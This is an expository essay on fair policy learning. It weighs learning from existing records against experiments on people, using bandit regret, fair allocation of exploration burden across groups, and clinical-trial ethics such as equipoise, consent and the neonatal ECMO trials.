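# Learning fair policies from existing records instead of experimenting on people

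## The choice between existing records and new experiments

Policy learning uses data to build a rule for deciding what to do with each person, such as who gets a loan or which course an unemployed person should take. Fair policy learning adds a condition about groups, for instance that the rule should not help men at the expense of women. The data can come from existing records or new experiments. Most organisations already hold records of past decisions and their outcomes. They can also experiment by choosing actions for some people partly to find out what those actions do. Experiments usually give clearer evidence about the effects of actions, but some people receive actions that turn out badly.

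Gultchin, Guo and colleagues (2023) tentatively favor existing records in *Pragmatic Fairness*. Their paper gives methods for learning a fair policy from historical data, and an appendix gives three reasons for leaving experiments aside. Collecting experimental data could harm people. It could also be unfair, because participants would bear the burden of teaching a learning agent, a program that picks actions and adjusts to the results. Finally, learning by trial suits products with low individual impact, such as software and internet applications, whose users interact with them often and lose little by taking part.

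The paper calls records "often more appropriate", which leaves room for exceptions. It spends only about two sentences on the point, so readers who want the full argument have to assemble it from other work. Its experiments don't test the claim either. They compare fair policies with unconstrained ones and with past practice, on partly simulated data, but never compare the use of records with a live trial. The abstract of the published version, *Pragmatic Fairness* (2024), adds the phrase "with no further experimentation", which makes the absence of experiments a condition of the problem, not a finding.

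### A job-training agency

A hypothetical job-training agency serves 1,000 applicants, 800 from group 1 and 200 from group 2. The groups differ in a sensitive attribute, which is a characteristic such as race, sex or disability that should not lead to unfair differences in treatment or outcomes. The agency offers a standard course, A, and a new one, B. Caseworkers have been using their own judgement to choose a course for each applicant, and the files record each past applicant's details, which course they were assigned and whether they later found work. The agency wants a better and fairer rule for assigning courses. It can work one out from the files, or it can randomly assign some applicants to A or B and wait to see who finds work.

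Real agencies have files like these. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) uses Swiss records of 64,262 people who were out of work in 2003. The records include the programmes caseworkers sent them to and how many of the following 31 months they spent in employment.

### Policies and predictions

A policy is a rule for choosing which action to take for a person with given characteristics. Examples are "everyone takes course A" and "people under 30 without a diploma take B, everyone else takes A". A policy may also leave part of the choice to chance, so $\pi(a\mid s,x)$ denotes the probability that it gives action $a$ to a person with sensitive attribute $s$ and other characteristics $x$. The baseline policy is the rule or practice that produced the records. This policy is often unwritten, and at the agency it is what the caseworkers did.

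Gultchin and colleagues use college admissions to show how prediction differs from policy learning. A prediction system trained on old admissions reproduces the old decisions, perhaps with a fairness correction. A policy system looks for the admissions that would lead to the best academic or economic results later, and can apply its fairness condition to those results.

Predicting an outcome accurately does not show how to change it. An agency might accurately forecast who will still be out of work in a year without knowing which action would change that. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes deployed systems that predict well on their training data but fail to improve people's health, schooling or job prospects. One example is Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropout, which an observational study suggested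 had little or no effect on students' success.

Fairness also means something different when applied to a policy. Bearth and colleagues imagine a country where women gain more from vocational training and men gain more from computer courses. A rule that maximises employment would send all women to vocational training and all men to computer courses. Everyone would get the more useful course, but a decision maker could still object that each group has no access to the other's programme. Action fairness limits how much decisions may differ between groups, while outcome fairness limits how much the results of those decisions may differ. A policy can satisfy one without satisfying the other.

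### Where the data come from

Observational data are records of decisions and outcomes under whatever rule was already in force. Interventional data come from deliberately choosing people's actions in order to learn their effects. The simplest example is a randomised trial, in which a lottery decides who takes B. Online learning is more elaborate, with an algorithm that chooses an action for each new person and uses the result to adjust before the next one arrives.

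It may seem odd that files produced by one rule can tell anyone about another. The reasoning runs through the average outcome $\mu(a,s,x)$ of people with attribute $s$ and characteristics $x$ who receive action $a$. If $p(s,x)$ is the share of such people among the applicants, the average outcome under a new policy is

$$V(\pi)=\sum_{s,x}p(s,x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s,x)\,\mu(a,s,x).$$

The agency controls only $\pi$. It can estimate the other two quantities from its files and then compute $V$ for a rule that nobody has used. This calculation assumes, as Gultchin and colleagues do in their model, that for people with the same characteristics on the same course, the chance of work does not depend on which rule sent them there. The calculation fails if caseworkers acted on something that the files omit and that also affects who finds work (a confounder), or if some kinds of people never took B (a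 lack of overlap).

Learning without new experiments can mean reusing data from a completed randomised trial as well as observational data from ordinary practice. *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (2026) deals with existing data, which can come from either source. An agency with an old trial of course B in its archive is fortunate, because it can reanalyse the data without asking anything more of the participants.

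Existing records are most useful when they include a little experimentation. *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) describes learning from logs as a way to find promising teaching strategies without experiments on humans. But it also recommends that educational platforms build deliberate exploration into the rules that generate their logs, because estimates become unreliable when a new rule departs far from the old one.

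### Exploration, bandits and regret

Researchers study live trial and error mostly under the name of bandits. The term comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look alike but pay out differently. In the basic version described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), an algorithm has a fixed number of actions and rounds. In each round, it picks one action and sees only that action's reward.

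The last condition matters most here, because decisions about people usually reveal only the outcome of the option chosen. An investor who buys one stock can look up how all the others did, but a news site that shows a reader one headline never learns whether the reader would have clicked on another. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (Chouldechova and Roth, 2018) lists lending, parole and sequential drug trials as examples of this problem. A lender cannot observe whether a rejected borrower would have repaid, and the agency cannot observe how a graduate of A would have fared after B.

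An algorithm that always picks the same action never learns whether another is better. Exploration means taking an action that does not look best now because its result will inform later decisions. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best on present information. When the algorithm also has some characteristics of each person before it chooses, it must learn a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on those characteristics, because the same action may suit some applicants and fail others.

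Regret measures what the learning costs. It is the outcome lost by not having taken the best action for each person, added up over everyone so far:

$$R_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_a \mu(a,s_i,x_i)-\mu(a_i,s_i,x_i)\Big].$$

If a certain kind of applicant has a 50% chance of work after A and a 40% chance after B, each one who goes to B adds 0.1 of a job to the expected loss, or regret, and a hundred of them add ten jobs. Theimprint of the algorithm's way of exploring on this loss can be large. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, simulated a seller choosing among 100 prices over 200,000 rounds. A standard method called UCB1, which favours actions with little data so far, had a regret of 6,734. Thompson sampling, which tries each action roughly in proportion to its chance of being the best, had a regret of 1,136. The regret in that simulation is a seller's lost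 profit, whereas at the agency it would be jobs that applicants didn't get.

Regret is a sum, so it does not show who bore the losses. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) starts from this gap. Patients who receive the worse treatment in a trial bear the burden of what everyone learns, and the paper asks whether any one race or age group bears too much of it. Regret also builds up when nobody experiments. If B is better for some applicants and caseworkers keep sending them to A, each of those applicants adds to the total, even though there is no trial for anyone to object to.

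(Some authors, Bearth and colleagues among them, use "regret" for the gap between the best possible policy and the one an analyst has learned. That describes a finished rule. The running total above describes the process of learning one.)

### What an experiment offers that records do not

Random assignment removes confounding because it doesn't depend on an applicant's motivation, savings or family. On average, the people assigned to A and B resemble each other, even in ways that nobody recorded. Existing records don't guarantee this. In the Swiss case, people with better prospects often found a job before a caseworker assigned them a programme, so they were more likely to be in the group without one. ASimple comparison would therefore have made the programmes look worse than they were. Bearth and colleagues adjusted for this by predicting when people without a programme would have started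 one, but they still had to assume that their data covered all other confounders.

An experiment also lets the agency try a policy directly. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) observe in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* that an online learner can generate new data under any policy, so checking the policy is automatic, while someone with only past data has to reason about what would have happened. Liu and colleagues, for example, describe a large pilot that randomised which caseworkers had access to a tool recommending the best programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations. Files from before the tool existed could hardly have revealed this, because they contain decisions and outcomes but no reactions to a tool.

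These are serious advantages. Rawat draws much the same line as Gultchin and colleagues. He calls online learning natural in digital markets, where experiments are cheap and feedback is instant, and turns to existing data where experiments are impossible or too costly. He also warns that learning from a fixed dataset cannot always replace experimentation, especially when past practice was far from the best and the decisions form long sequences.

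High stakes alone are not enough reason to choose existing records over an experiment. He goes too far in saying that a hospital cannot randomly assign treatments to learn the best dose, because doctors do randomise patients, under strict rules. Slivkins gives the design of ethical medical trials as the original application of bandits, where the aim is to get useful data with as little harm to patients as possible.

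### Harm and unfair burden

In the agency's case, the first two reasons Gultchin and colleagues give are distinct, though they are easy to confuse and the paper joins them with an "or".

Suppose that B is as good as A, but that a trial requires two extra days of interviews and skills tests. Nobody ends up worse trained, but if the agency recruits only at the office where most of group 2 applies, group 2 gives up the time while all 1,000 applicants share the knowledge. Now suppose that B is worse than A, and that the agency picks one applicant in ten at random from each group, 80 from group 1 and 20 from group 2. Both groups are represented proportionally, but the 100 participants still have a poorer chance of finding work. Recruiting more evenly would correct the unequal burden in the first trial but wouldn't reduce the harm in the second. That harm may also be unequal despite the proportional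 recruitment. If B is worse only for members of group 2, the 20 participants from that group bear all the harm.

In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) distinguish the two using terms from research ethics. Beneficence means minimising the risk to users, and justice means distributing that risk fairly. They add respect for persons, meaning the protection of users' autonomy, which is not among the reasons Gultchin and colleagues give. A trial could be wrong because nobody asked the participants, even if it was safe and its risks were evenly spread.

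Chouldechova and Roth frame the choice a little differently, in a way that challenges the preference for records. They also ask when the burdens of exploration fall disproportionately on one group, but they add a question about refusing to explore. If doctors think it immoral to give any patient a treatment they believe to be second best, how much does that slow learning, and does the delay itself cause unfairness? *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* (2022) raises the same concern about medicine, where exploration conflicts with the duty to treat each patient as well as possible. If the agency declines to experiment, it protects present applicants from course B if B is bad, but it may deny later applicants the benefit if B is good.

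### The order of decisions

The agency does best to start by estimating how many fewer people might find work because of a trial of B, and how that loss would divide between the 800 and the 200. If the loss would be close to zero for everybody, a small trial may well be better than any analysis of existing records. If it would not be negligible, someone has to judge whether the agency may impose it on people who came for help finding work.

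The agency next checks its records to find out why caseworkers chose as they did, and whether both groups took both courses often enough to compare. If the records pass, they can support a fair policy, which the agency then has to test as hard as it can without trying it on anyone. But relying on the records may itself be unfair, for instance if caseworkers hardly ever sent group 2 to B, so that the records contain almost nothing about what B would do for them. The agency can then reconsider an experiment, as small and safe as it can make it. An organisation that is choosing page layouts instead of courses may be able to skip most of these steps and learn from live experiments on its users.

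## Working out what exploration would cost and who would pay

Suppose every applicant to the agency has a 50% chance of work after course A and a 40% chance after course B, though nobody there knows the second figure yet. If all 1,000 take A, 500 find jobs. If a trial puts 200 of them on B instead, 200 × 0.10 = 20 fewer find jobs. The two groups can share this loss in very different ways.

| Who takes course B | Jobs lost, group 1 (800 people) | Jobs lost, group 2 (200 people) | Placement rate, group 1 | Placement rate, group 2 |
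|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 from group 2 | 0 | 20 | 50% | 40% |
| 160 from group 1, 40 from group 2 | 16 | 4 | 48% | 48% |
| 100 from each group | 10 | 10 | 48.75% | 45% |

Taking all 200 from group 2 lowers that group's placement rate by 10 points and does not change group 1's. It is also a bad experiment because nobody in group 2 would take A, so the agency could not separate the effect of the course from other differences between the groups.

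Drawing people in proportion to group size lowers each group's placement rate by 2 points. But it puts only 40 people from group 2 on B, too few to estimate its effect on that group precisely. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, would be about 9 points for group 2's result, nearly as large as the gap the agency is looking for. Drawing 100 people from each group reduces that error to 7 points but lowers the placement rate by 5 points in group 2 and 1.25 in group 1, because learning the same amount about a smaller group takes a larger share of its members.

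The agency has to do these calculations before it knows how good B is, so it should run them for several guesses. With the trial, 40 fewer people get jobs if B places 30%, and 20 more do if it places 60%. In the worst case, B places nobody and 100 fewer people get jobs.

A trial of fixed size can cause only a limited loss. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses this limit to distinguish experiments from exploration. An experiment runs on a chosen sample for a set period, so the operator can work out the possible loss in advance and knows who will bear it. Exploration changes the policy that everyone follows, so the loss can fall on anyone at any time.

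### Why a learning algorithm keeps trying the worse course

An online learning algorithm cannot try B on 200 people and then drop it for good, because B might be the better option and have done badly by chance. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) proves how much exploration is unavoidable.

Suppose the algorithm serves $T$ people and tries B on only $X$ of them, and that at a second agency B is slightly better than A. The two agencies differ only in the results of B, so when $X$ is small the algorithm will often behave the same way at both, which means sending most people at the second agency to A, the worse course there. The expected loss at one agency or the other is then at least of order $T e^{-cX}$, where $c$ measures how well a single result of B distinguishes the two agencies. The loss stays well below $T$ only if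 $X$ grows at least as fast as $\log T$.

Lai and Robbins worked out the exact minimum in 1985. As *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) states it, a learner that does well on every problem must in the long run try each inferior action at least

$$\frac{\log T}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

times. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how strongly one result, on average, distinguishes the inferior action from the best one. For success rates of 40% and 50% it is about 0.02, which makes the minimum about $50\log T$. Among 100,000 applicants, that is some 570 people on B and 57 lost jobs. Among a million it is 690 people and 69 jobs, so ten times as many applicants add only about a dozen lost jobs. The total grows slowly because most of the trying comes early. By the same formula, roughly half of the million applicants' loss falls on the first 1,000.

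The usual way to decide when to try an action again is an upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB. It gives each action a score made of its average result so far plus a margin for uncertainty, then picks the action with the highest score. In the original version of UCB1, which Slivkins describes, the score of action $a$ for person $t$ is

$$\hat\mu_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the average result and $n_a$ is the number of people who have had that action. Take the agency after 1,000 applicants, with 800 on A at 50% and 200 on B at 40%. A scores 0.50 + 0.13 = 0.63 and B scores 0.40 + 0.26 = 0.66. The next applicant goes to B, even though B looks worse, because the agency knows less about it. If the averages hold, about 60 more people take B before its margin has shrunk enough for A to come out ahead. After that the $\ln t$ term slowly widens B's margin again, and from time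 to time someone else gets B.

UCB1 uses a wider margin than it has to. With these success rates, it would send about 1,700 of 100,000 applicants to B, three times the theoretical minimum.

The margin also affects who bears the burden of exploration. *Signed Exposure* (2026), which studies systems that direct attention to people who may be harmed by it, points out that such a system picks people because it is uncertain about them. If the agency kept separate scores for its two groups, B's margin would stay wide for longer in group 2, simply because fewer of its members come to the agency.

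### The burden on each person

Based on everything the agency knows, applicant 1,001 would do better with option A. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes this kind of loss as a burden that future users impose on the current one, because the algorithm passes over the action that looks best only to benefit future users.

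A greedy algorithm, which never explores, spares the current applicant. But if the first few people on B happen to fail, it may never try B again, even if B is the better course. (Raghavan and colleagues also show that greedy learning can work well when the people it serves are varied enough.)

Average regret is a poor guide to this burden. In a drug trial where every round is a different patient, the average result can be high even if the trial tests drugs carelessly on the first few patients. Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022) give this example in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*. They replace the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which gives much more weight to one person's very poor prospects, and call the gap between this mean and the best action's expected result Nash regret. The standard UCB algorithm gives no meaningful guarantee on this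 measure. Their algorithm begins by choosing among the actions at random, so each early patient can expect at least a fixed fraction of the best result. Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2025), in *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits*, later found that ordinary UCB does nearly as well as possible when it follows such a random phase.

The geometric mean can differ depending on whether it is taken before or after the lottery. If every applicant has a one-in-five chance of B, everyone's prospects before the lottery are 48%, and so is the geometric mean. In *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, Ghosh (2026) objects to taking the mean at that stage because a clinical trial happens once and each patient gets one treatment, so there are no repeat trials to even out the outcomes. He therefore takes the mean over the actions people received.

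For the agency, the difference is small: the geometric mean after the lottery is 47.8%, and everyone's prospects before it are 48%. The difference grows large when B is terrible. If B placed only 5%, everyone's prospects before the lottery would be 41%, but the geometric mean after it would be under 32%. If B placed nobody, assigning even one person to B would reduce the mean to zero. Ghosh proves that no learner that tries every action can avoid this problem, and so has to assume that even the worst action does some good.

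### When one group's presence raises another's cost

Raghavan and colleagues constructed a case in which more data doesn't help everyone. A navigation service sends drivers to the same destination over one of two bridges and does not know which is better. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. In the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge and 5% can reach both. Out of a million drivers, 950,000 must take the top bridge, 47,500 must take the bottom one, and 2,500 can take either. Only those 2,500, all of them in the minority, can be harmed by a bad recommendation.

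The service uses LinUCB, a form of the upper-confidence-bound rule that takes account of each user's characteristics. When the majority is on the road, the service records about twenty times as many trips over the top bridge as over the bottom one. The bottom bridge therefore has the wider margin of uncertainty, and the service sends drivers who have a choice that way. If the service handles only the minority, most of its data come from the bottom bridge, so it sends drivers who have a choice over the top one. The bridges are so similar that the margins outweigh any observed difference in quality.

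If the top bridge is better, the minority would be better off without the majority. In the formal version, the better bridge has an average reward of 1/2 and the other has $1/2-1/\sqrt T$. The minority's regret stays below a constant when LinUCB runs on the minority alone, but grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt T$ when it runs on everyone. If the bottom bridge is better, these results are reversed. The same policy would suit both groups, since a good bridge is good for anyone who can reach it, so the harm comes entirely from the process of learning.

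No algorithm can avoid both bad cases. The proof compares the world where the top bridge is better with the one where the bottom bridge is. Each trip gives at most about $\tfrac{7}{2}\cdot\tfrac1T$ of information, measured by KL divergence, about which world it is. Over all $T$ trips this adds up to no more than 7/2, however large $T$ is, so no algorithm can reliably tell the worlds apart. In at least one of them, any algorithm has a fixed chance of picking the worse bridge for at least half of the drivers who have a choice. There are usually at least $T/800$ such drivers, each of whom loses $1/\sqrt T$, so the total loss is of order $\sqrt T$.

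The losses are tiny, though. With a million drivers, the 2,500 who have a choice lose at most 0.001 each, or 2.5 in total. For comparison, a single trip over the better bridge is worth 0.5 on average. The example proves that such harm can exist, but doesn't show whether it is ever large in practice.

Baek and Farias call it somewhat pathological because the gap between the bridges shrinks as the number of drivers grows. If the gap stays fixed while the number of drivers increases without limit, the drivers without a choice supply plenty of data on both bridges, and the minority's regret becomes negligible on the logarithmic scale. Without the majority, the minority would have to incur regret to learn about the top bridge whenever the bottom one is better, so in the long run the majority's presence can only help the minority.

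Both results are correct, and which one applies depends on the number of people and how much the actions' average outcomes differ. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) shows that the logarithmic formula reliably predicts UCB1's regret only when the gap, relative to the random variation in outcomes, is well above $\sqrt{K\log T/T}$ for $K$ actions and $T$ people. The two-bridge gap is always below that threshold. For the agency's two courses and 1,000 applicants, the threshold is a difference of about 6 points in placement rates. The assumed gap of 10 points is not far above it, so the agency can't rely much on the logarithmic formula, which describes regret in the long run.

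### Why the cheapest plan can put everything on one group

In the agency's case, a trial means 20 fewer people find jobs whoever takes part, so dividing it between the groups in proportion to their size loses no extra jobs. That changes if the groups have different prospects. Suppose A places 50% of group 1 but only 45% of group 2, while B places 40% of both. Trying B on 200 people from group 2 would then mean 10 fewer jobs, compared with 18 fewer in a proportional trial. An agency that cared only about the total would therefore experiment on group 2, which already does worse.

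Baek and Farias prove a general version of this. Their simplest case has two groups of equal size and three treatments. Both groups can receive the first treatment, which has an average result of 0. Each group also has its own treatment, with an average result of 0.5 in the first group and 0.7 in the second. The shared treatment is worse for both groups, but a learner has to try it often enough to find that out. Each trial lowers the average result by 0.5 in the first group and 0.7 in the second, so the total loss is smallest when all the trials are in the first group.

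An upper-confidence-bound rule produces the same division without anyone intending it. The shared treatment's score rises slowly as its margin widens. When the score passes 0.5, someone in the 0.5 group gets the treatment and the margin shrinks again. The score therefore almost never reaches 0.7, so the other group hardly ever has to try the treatment. In general, under any policy that minimises total regret in the long run, the group whose best option is poorest gains nothing from sharing information with the others.

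Their remedy treats the groups as parties to a bargain. Each group's gain is the regret it avoids compared with learning on its own. The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks the division that makes the product of these gains as large as possible. A plan that leaves any group with no gain makes the product zero and drops out. Moving some of the burden from one group to another is worthwhile if the first group's gain rises by a larger percentage than the second's falls. Nash showed that this is the only solution to satisfy four conditions:

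- no other plan is better for one party and at least as good for the rest;
- parties in identical positions get identical results;
- the units in which each party measures its gains make no difference;
- removing options that nobody would have chosen doesn't change the outcome.

In the bandit version, the algorithm keeps re-estimating each group's fair share of the trials. If an action still needs testing and the next person's group has done less than its share of the trials for it, the algorithm assigns that person the action. Otherwise, it assigns the action that currently looks best.

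Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, instead minimise the regret of whichever group loses most. They also give guarantees for a limited number of rounds, whereas Baek and Farias's guarantees hold only in the long run. The benefit depends on how many actions the groups have in common. If four groups share all their actions, the worst-case regret per group is about half of what each would face alone, but if they share none, cooperation does not reduce it.

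Baek and Farias's long-run formulas let us compare the rules on the three-treatment case. The figures are regret in multiples of $\log T$.

| Rule | 0.5 group | 0.7 group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | 4.0 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| Least total regret | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Nash bargaining | 3.0 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| Least regret for the group that loses most | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

Under Nash bargaining, the 0.7 group does about a quarter of the trials, and total regret rises by about 10%. Baek and Farias simulated the same case over 3,000 rounds and found a rise of 4.7%.

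The share of the savings from shared learning that fairness uses up isn't always so small. When groups got access to actions at random, the median share was 7% with three groups and under 2% with fifty. In a deliberately lopsided arrangement, where one group had access to every action and each of the others to only two, the median ranged from 33% to 52%.

Baek and Farias also applied the method to warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose can differ tenfold between patients. They fitted a model to the records of 5,700 patients whose doctors had found the correct dose by trial and error. They then calculated how much regret each of three racial groups, labelled A, B and C, would bear while an algorithm learned to choose between low, medium and high doses.

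Under the policy with the least total regret, racial group C bore 71.1 of the 78.6 units of regret, and shared learning reduced its regret by only 7.6 units. Nash bargaining raised that saving to 24.6, while the total saving across groups fell by 0.8%, from 100.4 to 99.6. Most of group C's gain came at the expense of group B, whose saving fell from 69.2 to 49.4. With patients grouped by age instead, bargaining reduced the total saving by 6.1%. These figures are long-run calculations from a fitted model, and no patient received a dose under either policy. They suggest that an organisation can sometimes redistribute a very uneven burden with little loss in the total saving.

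The fair split is unequal because the method starts from what each group would have suffered alone. Even after bargaining, group C bears 54.0 of the 79.4 units and group A bears none. Baek and Farias also don't address why one group has access to a better treatment than another. That inequality would remain even if everyone knew exactly how well each treatment worked.

### Learning from someone else's exploration

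An organisation can avoid the losses from exploring if another has already borne them. Jung and colleagues study a free rider who watches a self-reliant learner facing the same choices. Over $T$ rounds, the self-reliant learner's regret must grow at least as fast as $\log T$, while the free rider's can stay below a constant. The free rider only needs to check from time to time whether the other learner has tried every action often enough, fill in any gaps itself, and then take the action with the best average.

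If the other learner uses a UCB rule, a free rider can have constant regret without seeing the results, by copying whichever action that learner has chosen most often. This fails with a more erratic learner. Jung and colleagues describe one that occasionally spends a long stretch on the action that looks worst. It does this so rarely that its own expected regret still grows only logarithmically, but a free rider who copies its most frequent choice can have losses that grow in proportion to time.

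Copying is harder when people differ. A neighbouring agency's success with course B means little if its applicants are mostly recent graduates. Jung and colleagues prove that the free rider then needs to know both the characteristics of the other learner's people and their results. If either is missing, its regret again grows logarithmically in some cases. Even with both, the guarantee covers only a free rider whose characteristics are a weighted combination of those it observes.

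An agency that learns from its old files is in much the same position, because past applicants already bore the losses from whatever their caseworkers tried. But the caseworkers weren't following a UCB rule, so they may not have tried B often enough.

### Losses that regret does not count

Measuring harm by total regret assumes that later gains can make up for any loss. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try everything, on the assumption that all mistakes are recoverable. That is a poor assumption for serious medical errors and discriminatory sentencing, which they classify as catastrophes. If an action carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of irreparable harm, the average loss per person looks negligible, but if 1,000 people are exposed to it, there is about a 63% chance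 that at least one of them will be harmed.

One approach multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of averaging them, and lets the algorithm ask a mentor what to do. In general, an algorithm that consults the mentor less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. It can avoid this if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn and advice about one case carries over to similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to algorithms that must also earn a good reward. These algorithms follow an ordinary method in familiar situations and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. Both methods are of little use for a new drug or an untried course, because no mentor yet knows what is safe.

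Losing a job placement is usually easier to recover from than a medical error, but not always. During a year out of work, one applicant may lose some savings and another may lose a home, yet each counts as one lost job in the agency's total of 20.

The models also barely cover people who leave. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (2022) considers a website whose users may quit after a recommendation they don't like, so one bad choice can also lose all their later visits. Users who stay get better recommendations later, but most of the agency's applicants come only once. If 40 members of group 2 take course B and four miss out on jobs as a result, what the agency learns may help the next 200 people from that group. Under Nash bargaining, that would count as a gain for group 2, even though the four who missed out get none of it.

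## Judging whether people may be made to bear that cost

Doctors who test treatments also ask some people to bear a loss for the benefit of others, often with lives at stake. Most of the criteria for judging whether an organisation may do this come from medicine. It makes sense to start with the expected harm, because if a trial is too dangerous to offer, there is no need to consider consent. The next criteria, in order, are equipoise (real uncertainty among informed experts about which of the compared actions is better), the participants' freedom to refuse, and how the organisation selects them.

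*Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations in machine learning for clinical trials* lists seven requirements from a widely cited framework, including independent review and scientific validity. A trial too small to answer its question fails the validity requirement because it burdens its participants for nothing.

### Harm, and whether the agency could undo it

A reviewer would want to know how many fewer people the agency estimates might find jobs because of the trial, and what happens to someone who is still out of work after course B. If that person can start course A three months later, they have mostly lost time. If the agency pays for only one course per person, the loss may be permanent. Promising course A to anyone still out of work after B would cost the agency money but make the trial much easier to justify.

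US research rules treat a risk as minimal when it is no greater than the risks people ordinarily face in daily life. Two days of skills tests would meet that standard, but a ten-point drop in the chance of getting a job probably would not, so the agency needs to satisfy the other criteria.

### Equipoise

Anyone who joins a randomised trial may be assigned the action that turns out to be worse. According to *The ethics of clinical trials*, the prevailing answer is equipoise. This means that nobody knows which action is better, so researchers do not knowingly give any participant inferior treatment.

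An older reading applied this to the individual researcher, who had to have no preference between the treatments. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, objects that this makes controlled trials almost impossible to start or finish, because most researchers have a hunch about which treatment is better and the rest soon form one from early results. Freedman instead allows a trial to begin if the profession as a whole is in clinical equipoise, which *Duty and healing*, an account of his work, describes as "honest disagreement among expert clinicians". A doctor who favours one treatment can still take part, knowing that competent colleagues favour the other.

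Some of the agency's caseworkers might be convinced that B works while others think it a waste of time. That could amount to equipoise, but the agency also has to consider evidence from elsewhere. If several other agencies have already found that B places fewer people, this agency's caseworkers disagree only because they haven't seen those findings.

Even when experts are split on B overall, they may agree that it is useless for some applicants, such as those who can't follow lessons in English. The agency should leave those applicants out of the draw.

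It is harder to say when equipoise ends. *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* distinguishes two interpretations. The first is that equipoise ends as soon as early results favour a treatment, so researchers must immediately start giving it to more participants. The second is that equipoise lasts until the evidence would persuade the experts who disagree, so researchers can keep assigning participants with equal odds despite a few early results. Assigning whole offices to A or B instead of individuals would not avoid the problem, because, as *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* points out, accumulating results raise much the same worry in both kinds of trial.

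### The power to refuse

Even a harmless trial uses people for a purpose they may not share, and consent lets them decide whether to accept that. The agency would have to explain that it assigns courses by lottery and that one course may turn out worse. It would also have to make refusal safe, because applicants whose unemployment benefit depends on cooperating with a caseworker can hardly say no to that person. The agency could have someone else ask for consent, and guarantee that people who refuse get the course they would have had without the trial.

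Consent also affects the evidence. If mostly confident, well-qualified applicants agree to the trial, the agency learns what B does for them but little about what it does for everyone else. The agency can check its files to see how the people who refused differ, but only on the characteristics it recorded.

*Ethical considerations when companies study and fail to study their customers* observes that most of what companies learn by studying people comes from studies to which those people did not give specific, voluntary, informed consent.

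### Fair selection

In *The Belmont Report* (1979), a US national commission set out a principle of justice under which researchers should not choose people merely because they are easy to reach, dependent or easy to manipulate. The commission was concerned about groups such as welfare patients, ethnic minorities and people in institutions.

Nearly everyone who comes to a job-training agency depends on it. The agency still has a good reason to recruit them, because it is testing a course for people out of work, but it has no such reason to recruit only at the office where most of group 2 applies.

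The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a stricter rule in *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects* (1969). He argued that researchers should first recruit those who best understand the research, care most about its aim and are freest to refuse, beginning with themselves, and should turn last to people who are poor, badly informed or dependent. For the agency, this would mean starting with applicants who have savings and good qualifications.

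But B might work quite differently for group 2, and if B is good, the better-off applicants would get it first. Leaving people out can hurt them. *Multi-disciplinary fairness considerations* notes that vaccine trials have historically excluded pregnant women, who have often gone without protection against dangerous infections as a result. Jonas's order seems most useful for a risky first trial to check whether B does serious harm. A later trial has to include the people who will take the course.

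### The newborn ECMO trials

Nearly all of these tests were hard to apply to a series of trials on newborn babies with severe respiratory failure. Conventional treatment used ventilators and drugs. The alternative was extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen and returns it while the lungs rest. ECMO requires surgery on major blood vessels, and doctors feared it would cause bleeding in the brain.

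Before the trial reported in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (1985), Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues had used ECMO on 55 babies who seemed about to die, and 56% had survived. They believed that at least 80% of the babies eligible for the new trial would die on conventional treatment. A bioethics course at the NIH, the US medical research agency, shows how a doctor in that position can argue for or against a trial. Proof that ECMO works might persuade other hospitals to use it and save many more babies, but to get that proof the doctor must withhold from some babies a treatment that could save them.

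Bartlett and colleagues were unwilling to withhold ECMO from half the babies, so they compromised by using a "randomized play-the-winner" rule, which works like drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with one ball for each treatment. For each baby, the researchers draw a ball, give the treatment it represents, and put the ball back. If the baby survives, they add another ball for the same treatment. If the baby dies, they add one for the other treatment.

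The first baby was randomly assigned to ECMO and lived. The second was assigned to conventional treatment and died, which brought the third baby's odds of getting ECMO to three to one. The next eight were all assigned to ECMO and lived. Random assignment then ended under a rule fixed in advance, and two more babies received ECMO and survived. In total, all eleven babies who received ECMO survived, and the one who received conventional treatment died.

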